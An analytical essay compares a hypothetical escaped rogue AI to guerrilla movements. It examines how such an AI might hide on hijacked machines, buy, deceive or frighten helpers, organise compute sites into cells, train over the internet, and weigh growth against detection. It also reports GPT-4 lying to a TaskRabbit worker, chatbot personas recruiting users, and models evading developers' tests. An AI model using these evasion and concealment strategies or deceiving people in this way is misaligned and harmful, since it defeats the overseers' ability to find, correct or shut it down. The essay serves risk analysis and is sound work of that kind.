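In some respects, an AI can probably get information more easily than guerrillas can. A guerrilla band needs a villager to tell it when the army's lorries leave the barracks. An AI that can read an administrator's email may learn days ahead that the company plans to wipe its servers. But once investigators suspect that the AI is reading their email, they can plan the search in a room without computers, and the AI has no loyal cleaner or driver in the building to warn it.

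Physical work is harder to replace. Somebody has to change a failed power supply, carry a server out of a building before a raid, or tell the police at the door that there is nothing inside. A technician will change the power supply for an ordinary fee, but lying to the police requires someone willing to risk prison for an AI. A state sponsor or the human allies Karnofsky imagined could provide such people, but both would have to want something in return.

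### Silence without sympathy

The owner of a hijacked television box may protect an AI for years by not noticing it. In practice this can be as useful as Samuel's silence, and the AI does not have to earn it by behaving well, because the owner does not know it is there.

Samuel knew about the rebels but had reasons not to report them, since he hated the government soldiers and the rebels had threatened his family. If questions lead a company to discover a rogue AI on its server, it has no such reasons to stay silent. The company is losing computing power, may be liable for what the AI does, and can end the problem by switching off the machine. Reporting is also much safer for an office manager who calls the IT department than it was for an Iraqi hotline caller, who risked torture and death if insurgents found the number on his phone.

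Searchers can also warn millions of owners at once, by email or through a software update. Some will ignore the warning, as many Conficker victims did, and people who like their free television may decide to live with the risk. But their motive is convenience, so they might stop using the box if their internet provider cut them off or offered a free replacement.

An AI could try to frighten the owners of hacked computers into silence. Ransomware gangs already threaten to publish stolen files, and some companies pay them and keep quiet. A threat can work on a company that has something to hide, but it also reveals the intruder. If the company calls the police anyway, the AI has lost its cover.

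### Hired and deceived helpers

An AI can get some help from people who have no sympathy for it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the evaluation group that later became METR tested whether the model could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher helped the model throughout, including by operating the website for it, so the test is better evidence of how readily the worker accepted a plausible answer than of the model's ability to act independently.

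AI agents can now hire people more easily. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let them book people for errands and other physical tasks. In its first days, the people offering to work far outnumbered the agents offering jobs.

People will also host machines for strangers. Christina Chapman kept laptops in her Arizona home for North Korean IT workers who were pretending to live in the United States. They worked remotely through the laptops, so their employers saw American internet connections. The scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million. Agents searched her house in October 2023 and found more than 90 laptops, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. An AI with money could plausibly buy the same service, and the person providing it might believe the customer was human.

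Helpers like these are consumers in Weinstein's sense. They have no reason to stay loyal if the payments stop or if investigators offer a lighter sentence for talking. Suppose each helper has a 2% chance per month of going to the police or getting caught. With five helpers, the chance that neither happens to any of them in a year is about 30%. With 50, it is about one in 180,000. An AI could limit the damage by telling each helper very little, as underground movements do, but helpers who don't know what they are hiding also won't know when they need to hide it better.

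### People who become attached to an AI

Some people care about particular AI models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that could still have been several hundred thousand people. Users signed petitions, posted under the slogan "keep4o" and threatened to cancel their subscriptions, but OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

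The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months by making its shutdown unpopular with customers, which is more like protesting a war than hiding a fugitive. The users could not have sheltered the model, because nobody outside OpenAI had the weights. Most of them were asking a company to keep selling a legal product, and it would be unfair to assume they would have broken the law for it.

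Some chatbot users have come closer to actively helping an AI. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a LessWrong post by Adele Lopez, describes chatbot personas that appeared in long conversations from about April 2025, mostly with GPT-4o. The personas talked about spirals, awakening and the rights of AIs. Some users posted the personas' manifestos on Reddit, set up forums for them, and shared prompts intended to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. In effect, these users copied a pattern of behaviour from one conversation to another, at the chatbot's suggestion or with its encouragement.

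Lopez worked from public posts, which can't show how common this was or how much of it was the users' own idea. The users were also copying text rather than a working AI, and the persona stopped whenever the company changed or withdrew the underlying model. But the users did this work without pay, unlike the hired helpers.

A single sympathiser inside an AI company might matter more than thousands of people on Reddit. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He said it had asked for a lawyer and he had introduced it to one. Google dismissed him after he made his claims public. Lemoine argued his case openly and did not try to smuggle the model out, but an employee with the same belief and access to the weights could copy them, which no outside admirer could do.

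A capable AI might also create its own sympathisers. In experiments, conversations with chatbots have shifted people's political opinions, but persuading someone to hide a server from the police is much harder than changing their mind about a policy.

An AI in hiding would also risk being reported if it asked for help openly. It could argue for a cause while concealing that it is a rogue AI, but its supporters would then be loyal to the cause rather than to the AI, and might feel betrayed when they found out.

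Polls in the United States have regularly found more people worried about AI than excited about it. Opinion is generally more favorable in much of Asia than in Europe and North America.

But general attitudes to AI are a poor guide to whether people would help one that had escaped human control. Excitement about AI products is weak evidence that they would, and a person who worries about AI may still use it every day. An AI would also need very few helpers. If one American adult in 100,000 were willing to help, that would be about 2,700 people, more than the number of fighters Fearon and Laitin thought could sustain a civil war.

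Looking for people willing to protect it would be dangerous for an AI. If it approached strangers at random, it would meet about 100,000 people for every willing one. Even if only 1% of the others reported it, the police would receive about 1,000 reports before it found a helper. It would do better to look for people who have already posted that they would protect an AI, but investigators can read those posts too.

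## From surviving to gaining power

A rogue AI might survive for years with a few willing helpers and some neglected machines. Guerrillas who survived that long have usually had to change how they fought before they could take power.

### The stages of protracted war

Mao described this change in 1938, ten months into China's war with Japan, in lectures that appear in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. He expected the war to pass through three stages.

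| Stage | What Japan would do | What China would do | Main form of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Advance and take cities | Retreat without losing its army | Mobile warfare |
| Stalemate | Hold what it had taken | Wear Japan down from behind its lines | Guerrilla warfare |
| Counter-offensive | Retreat | Recover its territory | Mobile warfare, with more attacks on fixed positions |

In mobile warfare, regular units move quickly over a wide area and fight where they have the advantage. Guerrilla warfare was the main form of fighting only during the stalemate. Mao thought it might leave Japan holding about a third of the territory it had occupied, but he did not think it could drive the Japanese out. He wanted China to keep a large regular army throughout the war, and said China would also need foreign help and changes inside Japan to win.

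Japan surrendered in 1945 after losing to other countries, before China could launch the counter-offensive Mao had planned. The civil war that followed fits his stages better. The communists had about 900,000 regular troops in 1945, by their own count, and the Soviet army in Manchuria let them take large stocks of Japanese weapons. In the Huaihai campaign, from November 1948 to January 1949, about 600,000 communist soldiers destroyed a Nationalist force of similar size in open battle. More than five million peasants carried supplies for the communists, according to official Chinese figures.

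In Vietnam, the regular army came from the north. The Vietcong lost so many fighters in the Tet Offensive of 1968 that northern soldiers did most of the later fighting. North Vietnam attacked with tanks and heavy artillery in 1972, but the South Vietnamese army stopped the offensive with help from American bombers. In 1975, when the bombers did not return, a similar offensive took Saigon in less than two months.

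That army needed far more outside supplies than the communist fighters in the south, who had each got by on 50 grams a day in 1967. One of its T-54 tanks held about 800 litres of diesel, enough to drive some 400 kilometres. That fuel weighed as much as a day's outside supplies for more than 13,000 of those fighters. North Vietnam got tanks from the Soviet Union and China, and built roads and a fuel pipeline through the mountains to keep them moving.

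Colombia's FARC fought for 52 years without winning. It grew on drug money to nearly 20,000 fighters by about 2000, and from 1996 it overran several army bases with hundreds of fighters at a time. The government responded with helicopters and other aircraft, many of which the United States paid for. These could destroy guerrillas who gathered in large groups. The FARC went back to small units and made peace in 2016. Its political party won less than 1% of the vote two years later.

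Algeria's National Liberation Front won mainly because the French left. By 1960 French offensives had broken up most of its larger units inside the country, and electric fences kept out the regular army it had built in Tunisia and Morocco. But the guerrillas held out until France grew tired of the war, and Algeria became independent in July 1962. The Front's leaders then fought over who would govern, and the army from across the border decided the outcome by marching on Algiers.

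People fighting a rogue AI could not leave as the French did, so an AI that wanted power would probably have to grow.

### Hiding and growing

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, argues in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* that an escaped AI's need to grow conflicts with its need to hide. It has to hide from people and other AIs, improve itself enough to have an advantage over them, and accumulate money, allies, compute and robots. A large training run would make it easier to detect. Gathering resources would also expose it and leave less time for improving itself. An AI that only hid would have no advantage over the others.

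Turchin accepts that an AI could plan separate periods for each task, but this would take longer than if it had free use of a data centre. Turchin is more worried about an AI that pretends to be loyal and helps the owner of a large AI company gain power, because such an AI would have to hide its aims but not its hardware.

In the LessWrong exchange on Segerie's post, one participant suggested that rogue AIs would have more skilled labour than any human organisation has ever had. Another replied that more labour would make them easier to detect and shut down.

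A simple model illustrates the conflict. Suppose an AI runs on N sites, and searchers find each site at a rate of h per day. They usually find only that site, which the AI replaces. But with probability q, the find leads them to all the others. The AI therefore loses the whole network at a rate of hqN per day, and the network's expected life in days is:

T = 1/(hqN)

Multiplying by N gives the expected amount of work the network can do, measured in site-days:

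NT = 1/(hq)

The average number of site-days the network provides doesn't depend on how many sites it has. If h is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the average is 100,000.

| Sites | Expected life | Expected total work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 days | 100,000 site-days |
| 1,000 | 100 days | 100,000 site-days |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 100,000 site-days |

If a job takes S site-days, the chance of finishing it before searchers expose the network is e^(−hqS), which doesn't depend on N either. A job of 10,000 site-days has a 90% chance of success, and one of 300,000 has a 5% chance. A larger network finishes sooner but is no more likely to finish. In this model, an AI that keeps its network small can expect to stay hidden longer but not to get more done.

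These values of h and q are invented, but a single discovery can expose a whole organisation. The Greek terrorist group 17 November killed 23 people over 27 years without the police catching any of its members. In June 2002 a bomb went off in one member's hands. His capture led the police to the group's hideouts, and within weeks they had arrested most of the others.

Dividing the sites into separate cells can increase the total number of site-days. If discovering a site can expose only the cell it belongs to, each of k cells provides 1/(hq) site-days, for a total of k/(hq). With 10,000 sites in 100 cells, each cell lasts 1,000 days on average, and together they provide ten million site-days instead of the 100,000 that undivided sites would provide.

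That is true only if the cells have nothing in common, but copies of one model share many habits and weaknesses. If one exposed cell in a hundred leads searchers to all the rest, and the AI replaces the cells it loses before then, its 10,000 sites last 1,000 days on average. The total is still ten million site-days, but once again adding sites does not increase it.

The model also keeps h constant. A busy site is probably easier to find than a quiet one, and a large network would attract more searchers, so growth could be riskier than in the model. But an AI that learned from its losses might lower h.

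### Whether time favours the hidden side

Mao's strategy depended on a long war. He expected it to drain Japan's money and morale while China gained experience, better forces and foreign help, until China became the stronger side.

A rogue AI's opponents are more likely to get stronger. AI companies already have far more compute than a rogue AI could plausibly steal or rent, and they keep adding more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a rogue AI whose compute stayed the same would fall behind those runs by a further factor of 125 in three years. The people searching for it could also use each new generation of models.

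The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has examined what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with loyal AIs could copy any strategy a rogue AI might use to gain influence. If this is right, and the loyal AIs are as capable as the rogue one, a rogue AI that starts with a thousandth of the world's resources should end up with about the same share. The assumption could fail if the rogue AI will do things its opponents refuse to do, such as commit fraud, or if destroying things is easier than protecting them.

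A rogue AI might keep up with newer models by training better successors or downloading each new open-weight model. A downloaded model would not necessarily share its goals, and a successor might not either, since human developers have not found a reliable way to give a model the goals they want.

### Training over the internet

Large training runs usually take place in data centres because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data after every step. Epoch AI calculated that training a model with 671 billion weights over ordinary home internet connections would take about 5,000 years if the computers exchanged everything at each step.

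Researchers have reduced this problem by letting each site train alone for many steps before sharing a compressed summary of its changes. The sites' copies of the model diverge between updates, which wastes some of the work. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run spread over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a run in one place.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that was trained this way. Up to 20 contributors took part at a time, most of them with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are faster than H100s. They alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the usual way and released in 2023, scored 65.6%.

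In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used much weaker hardware. They divided a model with 8.6 billion weights among 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, and trained it in 40 days. The run continued even as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, it processed 63% as much text as a comparable run on H100s in a data centre. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a smaller run that produced a model with two billion weights on 16 separate GPUs.

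These projects show that training can tolerate slow connections and unreliable machines, both of which a rogue AI would probably have. But none of them had to hide. Lidin and colleagues rewarded contributors through a public blockchain, and Avraham and colleagues let anyone follow their run on a website.

Models trained over the internet are also well behind the best ones. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models. The runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, which would close the gap in five and a half years if they and the leading models both kept growing at their current rates. Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030, because the projects would struggle to gather enough hardware. Judging by past volunteer projects and the Bitcoin network, it thinks they could grow by a factor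 of 30 to 3,000. Those networks could advertise for members, but a rogue AI could do so only by lying about what it was.

If each hidden site in the model is a server with eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed, 100,000 site-days amount to about 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly that many. An AI with those values of h and q could therefore expect to do about as much computation as it took to train a leading 2023 model before searchers exposed it.

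It would probably do worse than that, because the sites have to exchange data for weeks or months during training, which makes finding one more likely to lead to the others. Suppose this raises q from 0.01 to 0.5. A network of 330 sites would then last about six days on average, and its chance of lasting the 40 days that Avraham and colleagues needed would be about 0.1%, compared with 88% if q stayed at 0.01.

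### Whether anyone would notice

One reader told Turchin that training a model in secret is easy, since outsiders know nothing about the training runs of startups such as SSI and Thinking Machines. Turchin replied that the startups' data centre providers presumably know who their customers are. These startups keep their methods secret, but the public knows that they exist and who runs them. A rogue AI would have to hide those facts too, or find people to run such a company for it.

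Most research on secret training is about governments or companies that might break an international agreement, but some of it applies to a rogue AI. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well inspectors could find hidden data centres. Satellites can reliably detect those that draw more than ten megawatts (about 10,000 H100s' worth), but may miss smaller ones. They also estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary companies, but some could be in a hidden facility.

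MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, is more confident that somebody would notice. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), it expects a secret training run at the level of the leading models to need tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit each site, and any of them could report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also expects training on thousands of consumer devices to involve many accomplices.

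An AI that used hijacked machines could do without most of those accomplices, because the owners would maintain the hardware without knowing what it was running. But training keeps a machine under heavy load for weeks, which would give the owners more reason to investigate than occasional use would.

### How a hidden AI could gain ground

Several writers have imagined escaped AIs that overcome these difficulties. In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* (2022), an AI takes over a billion devices through a software flaw and uses them to train itself. Governments try to lock down the internet, but the lockdown mostly stops law-abiding companies, while the AI's networks keep running.

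Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025) begins with an AI that has copies both on the internet and inside the company that built it. The copy inside keeps improving while running on the company's hardware, and it works with the copies outside. In Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), weak AIs escape and infect many computers but cause disruption rather than a takeover.

These scenarios are fiction, so they are evidence only of what their authors thought an AI would need. Branwen's AI depends on training very efficiently across scattered devices, which is much harder than the story suggests. Clymer's route is more plausible because it avoids the conflict between hiding and growing, since a large training run in an AI company's data centre surprises nobody. But Clymer's AI needs to work undisturbed inside the company more than it needs to hide on the internet.

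The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that some OpenAI and Anthropic models have at least begun to get out of their developers' tests, though these models had no plan to take power.

Better algorithms could also help a hidden AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that algorithmic progress makes small amounts of compute more and more capable. If training became three times as efficient every year, a given result would take 1/243 as much compute after five years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute.

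Better algorithms would not help a rogue AI catch up with the leading companies, because those companies can use them too. Whether that matters depends on the AI's goal. It would have to outdo its rivals to win a market or a war, but it might only have to reach a certain level of skill to design a dangerous virus, and it could do so years after the leading models did. Its chances would then improve the longer it survived, unless people used those years to prepare vaccines and other defences.

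A pause in AI development would also help a hidden AI if it kept working while everyone else stopped. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that, at today's pace of progress, a training run should last no more than about four and a half months, because a run that starts later with better technology will overtake a longer one. Under a strict pause, the limit would be about two years, so even slow training could be worthwhile.

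One commenter on Segerie's post thought that governments able to agree on a major slowdown could also agree to cut off most of the compute available to rogue AIs. Another thought that cutting them off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the companies down, and guessed that having powerful AIs at large would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. In the Washington exercise, a copy of the rogue AI survived the shutdown, and the players had also switched off the AIs that might have competed with it.

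### Whether guerrillas refute resource convergence

In the second half of the twentieth century, the weaker side won about half of all very unequal wars. On one reading, this refutes resource convergence, because an agent that can win without many resources has little need to acquire them.

But resource convergence is only the claim that more resources would usually help, so it is consistent with the poorer side sometimes winning. Guerrillas who win with rifles, for example, might have won sooner with artillery.

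The other reading is that guerrillas make up for the resources they lack with others, and look for more when they can. Mao's lectures support this reading. He criticised people who thought weapons decide everything, and argued that people matter more. But in the same passage he predicted that China's military and economic power would grow. His army later took all the Japanese weapons it could get.

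The FARC also expanded when it was safer to do so. In 1998 the Colombian government withdrew its forces from an area the size of Switzerland so that peace talks could begin. The FARC used the area to recruit and train fighters and to hold hostages, until the talks collapsed in 2002.

A critic could object that the second reading makes resource convergence impossible to disprove. If mountains, patience and popularity all count as resources, then every winner must have had plenty of resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a similar problem with the word "power" in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow points out that if power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition. But birthday candles are useful in the same sense if you can have them without giving anything up, and nobody concludes that AIs will collect them.

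Resource convergence can be tested if the list of resources is fixed before anyone looks at who won. The list could include only things an agent can acquire and use for many purposes, such as money, weapons, recruits and compute. Mountains would not be on it, though they may substitute for some things that are. The claim would be weaker if groups with very different goals regularly turned down money or weapons they could have obtained easily and safely. It would also be weaker if extra supplies made no difference to groups in similar terrain, or if groups did not expand when the danger of discovery fell.

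The evidence so far mostly favours the claim. Insurgents who kept a foreign sponsor won far more often than those who lost one, and governments that cut off their enemies' tangible support nearly always won. The group 17 November is a partial exception. It robbed banks and stole rockets from an army depot, so it wanted money and weapons, but it stayed small for 27 years. Each new recruit could have betrayed it.

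The model of hidden sites shows when such caution makes sense. Adding one site raises the daily risk of losing everything by hq. Let b be what the site is worth to the AI per day, and V the value of everything it would lose if searchers exposed it. Another site is worth having only if:

b > hqV

With h at 0.001 and q at 0.01, the AI should stop adding sites if V is more than 100,000 times b. Resources would still be useful to it, but not worth the risk of acquiring them.

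Gallow argues that Bostrom conflates these two ideas in his thesis. Like Carlsmith in his employee example, Gallow thinks we can't predict whether an AI will pursue resources from their usefulness alone.

To test the thesis, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what an AI wants and treats its desires as random. Every possible future starts with the same expected value to the AI, and learning how much it values one future tells us nothing about how much it values the others. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, the AI is equally likely to prefer either action in any single choice between two, even if one is to take over a thousand servers and the other is to do nothing.

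With three or more actions, the choice is biased towards those that leave less to chance. An action's value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An average of many random values tends to be middling, so an action with one certain outcome is more likely to be the best choice, and also more likely to be the worst. If the outcomes' values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.32 for ten equally likely outcomes.

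For an AI in hiding, this bias might favour staying put, since nobody can be sure how searchers would respond to a larger network. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards actions that leave more choices later. More resources often mean more choices, but Gallow argues that the two are different and finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and he doubts that the existing accounts lead to a dangerous conclusion.

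Gallow's proof depends heavily on the AI's desires being random. Most random desires would look nothing like goals. For example, an AI might love a future in which it takes over a server on a Tuesday and hate an otherwise identical one in which it does so on a Wednesday. But developers train AIs to complete tasks, many of which require compute or money. Gallow acknowledges that training may make an AI's desires less random, but sets the point aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

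Nearly all guerrillas want to govern territory that somebody else governs, and a stronger enemy is trying to stop them. Their behavior therefore can't show what agents with very different goals would do. It does suggest that an agent in a similar contest, such as a rogue AI that wants to take power from people, will look for more resources whenever the danger of doing so is low enough. An AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi on one forgotten server might never look for another, unless it judged that the server might break.
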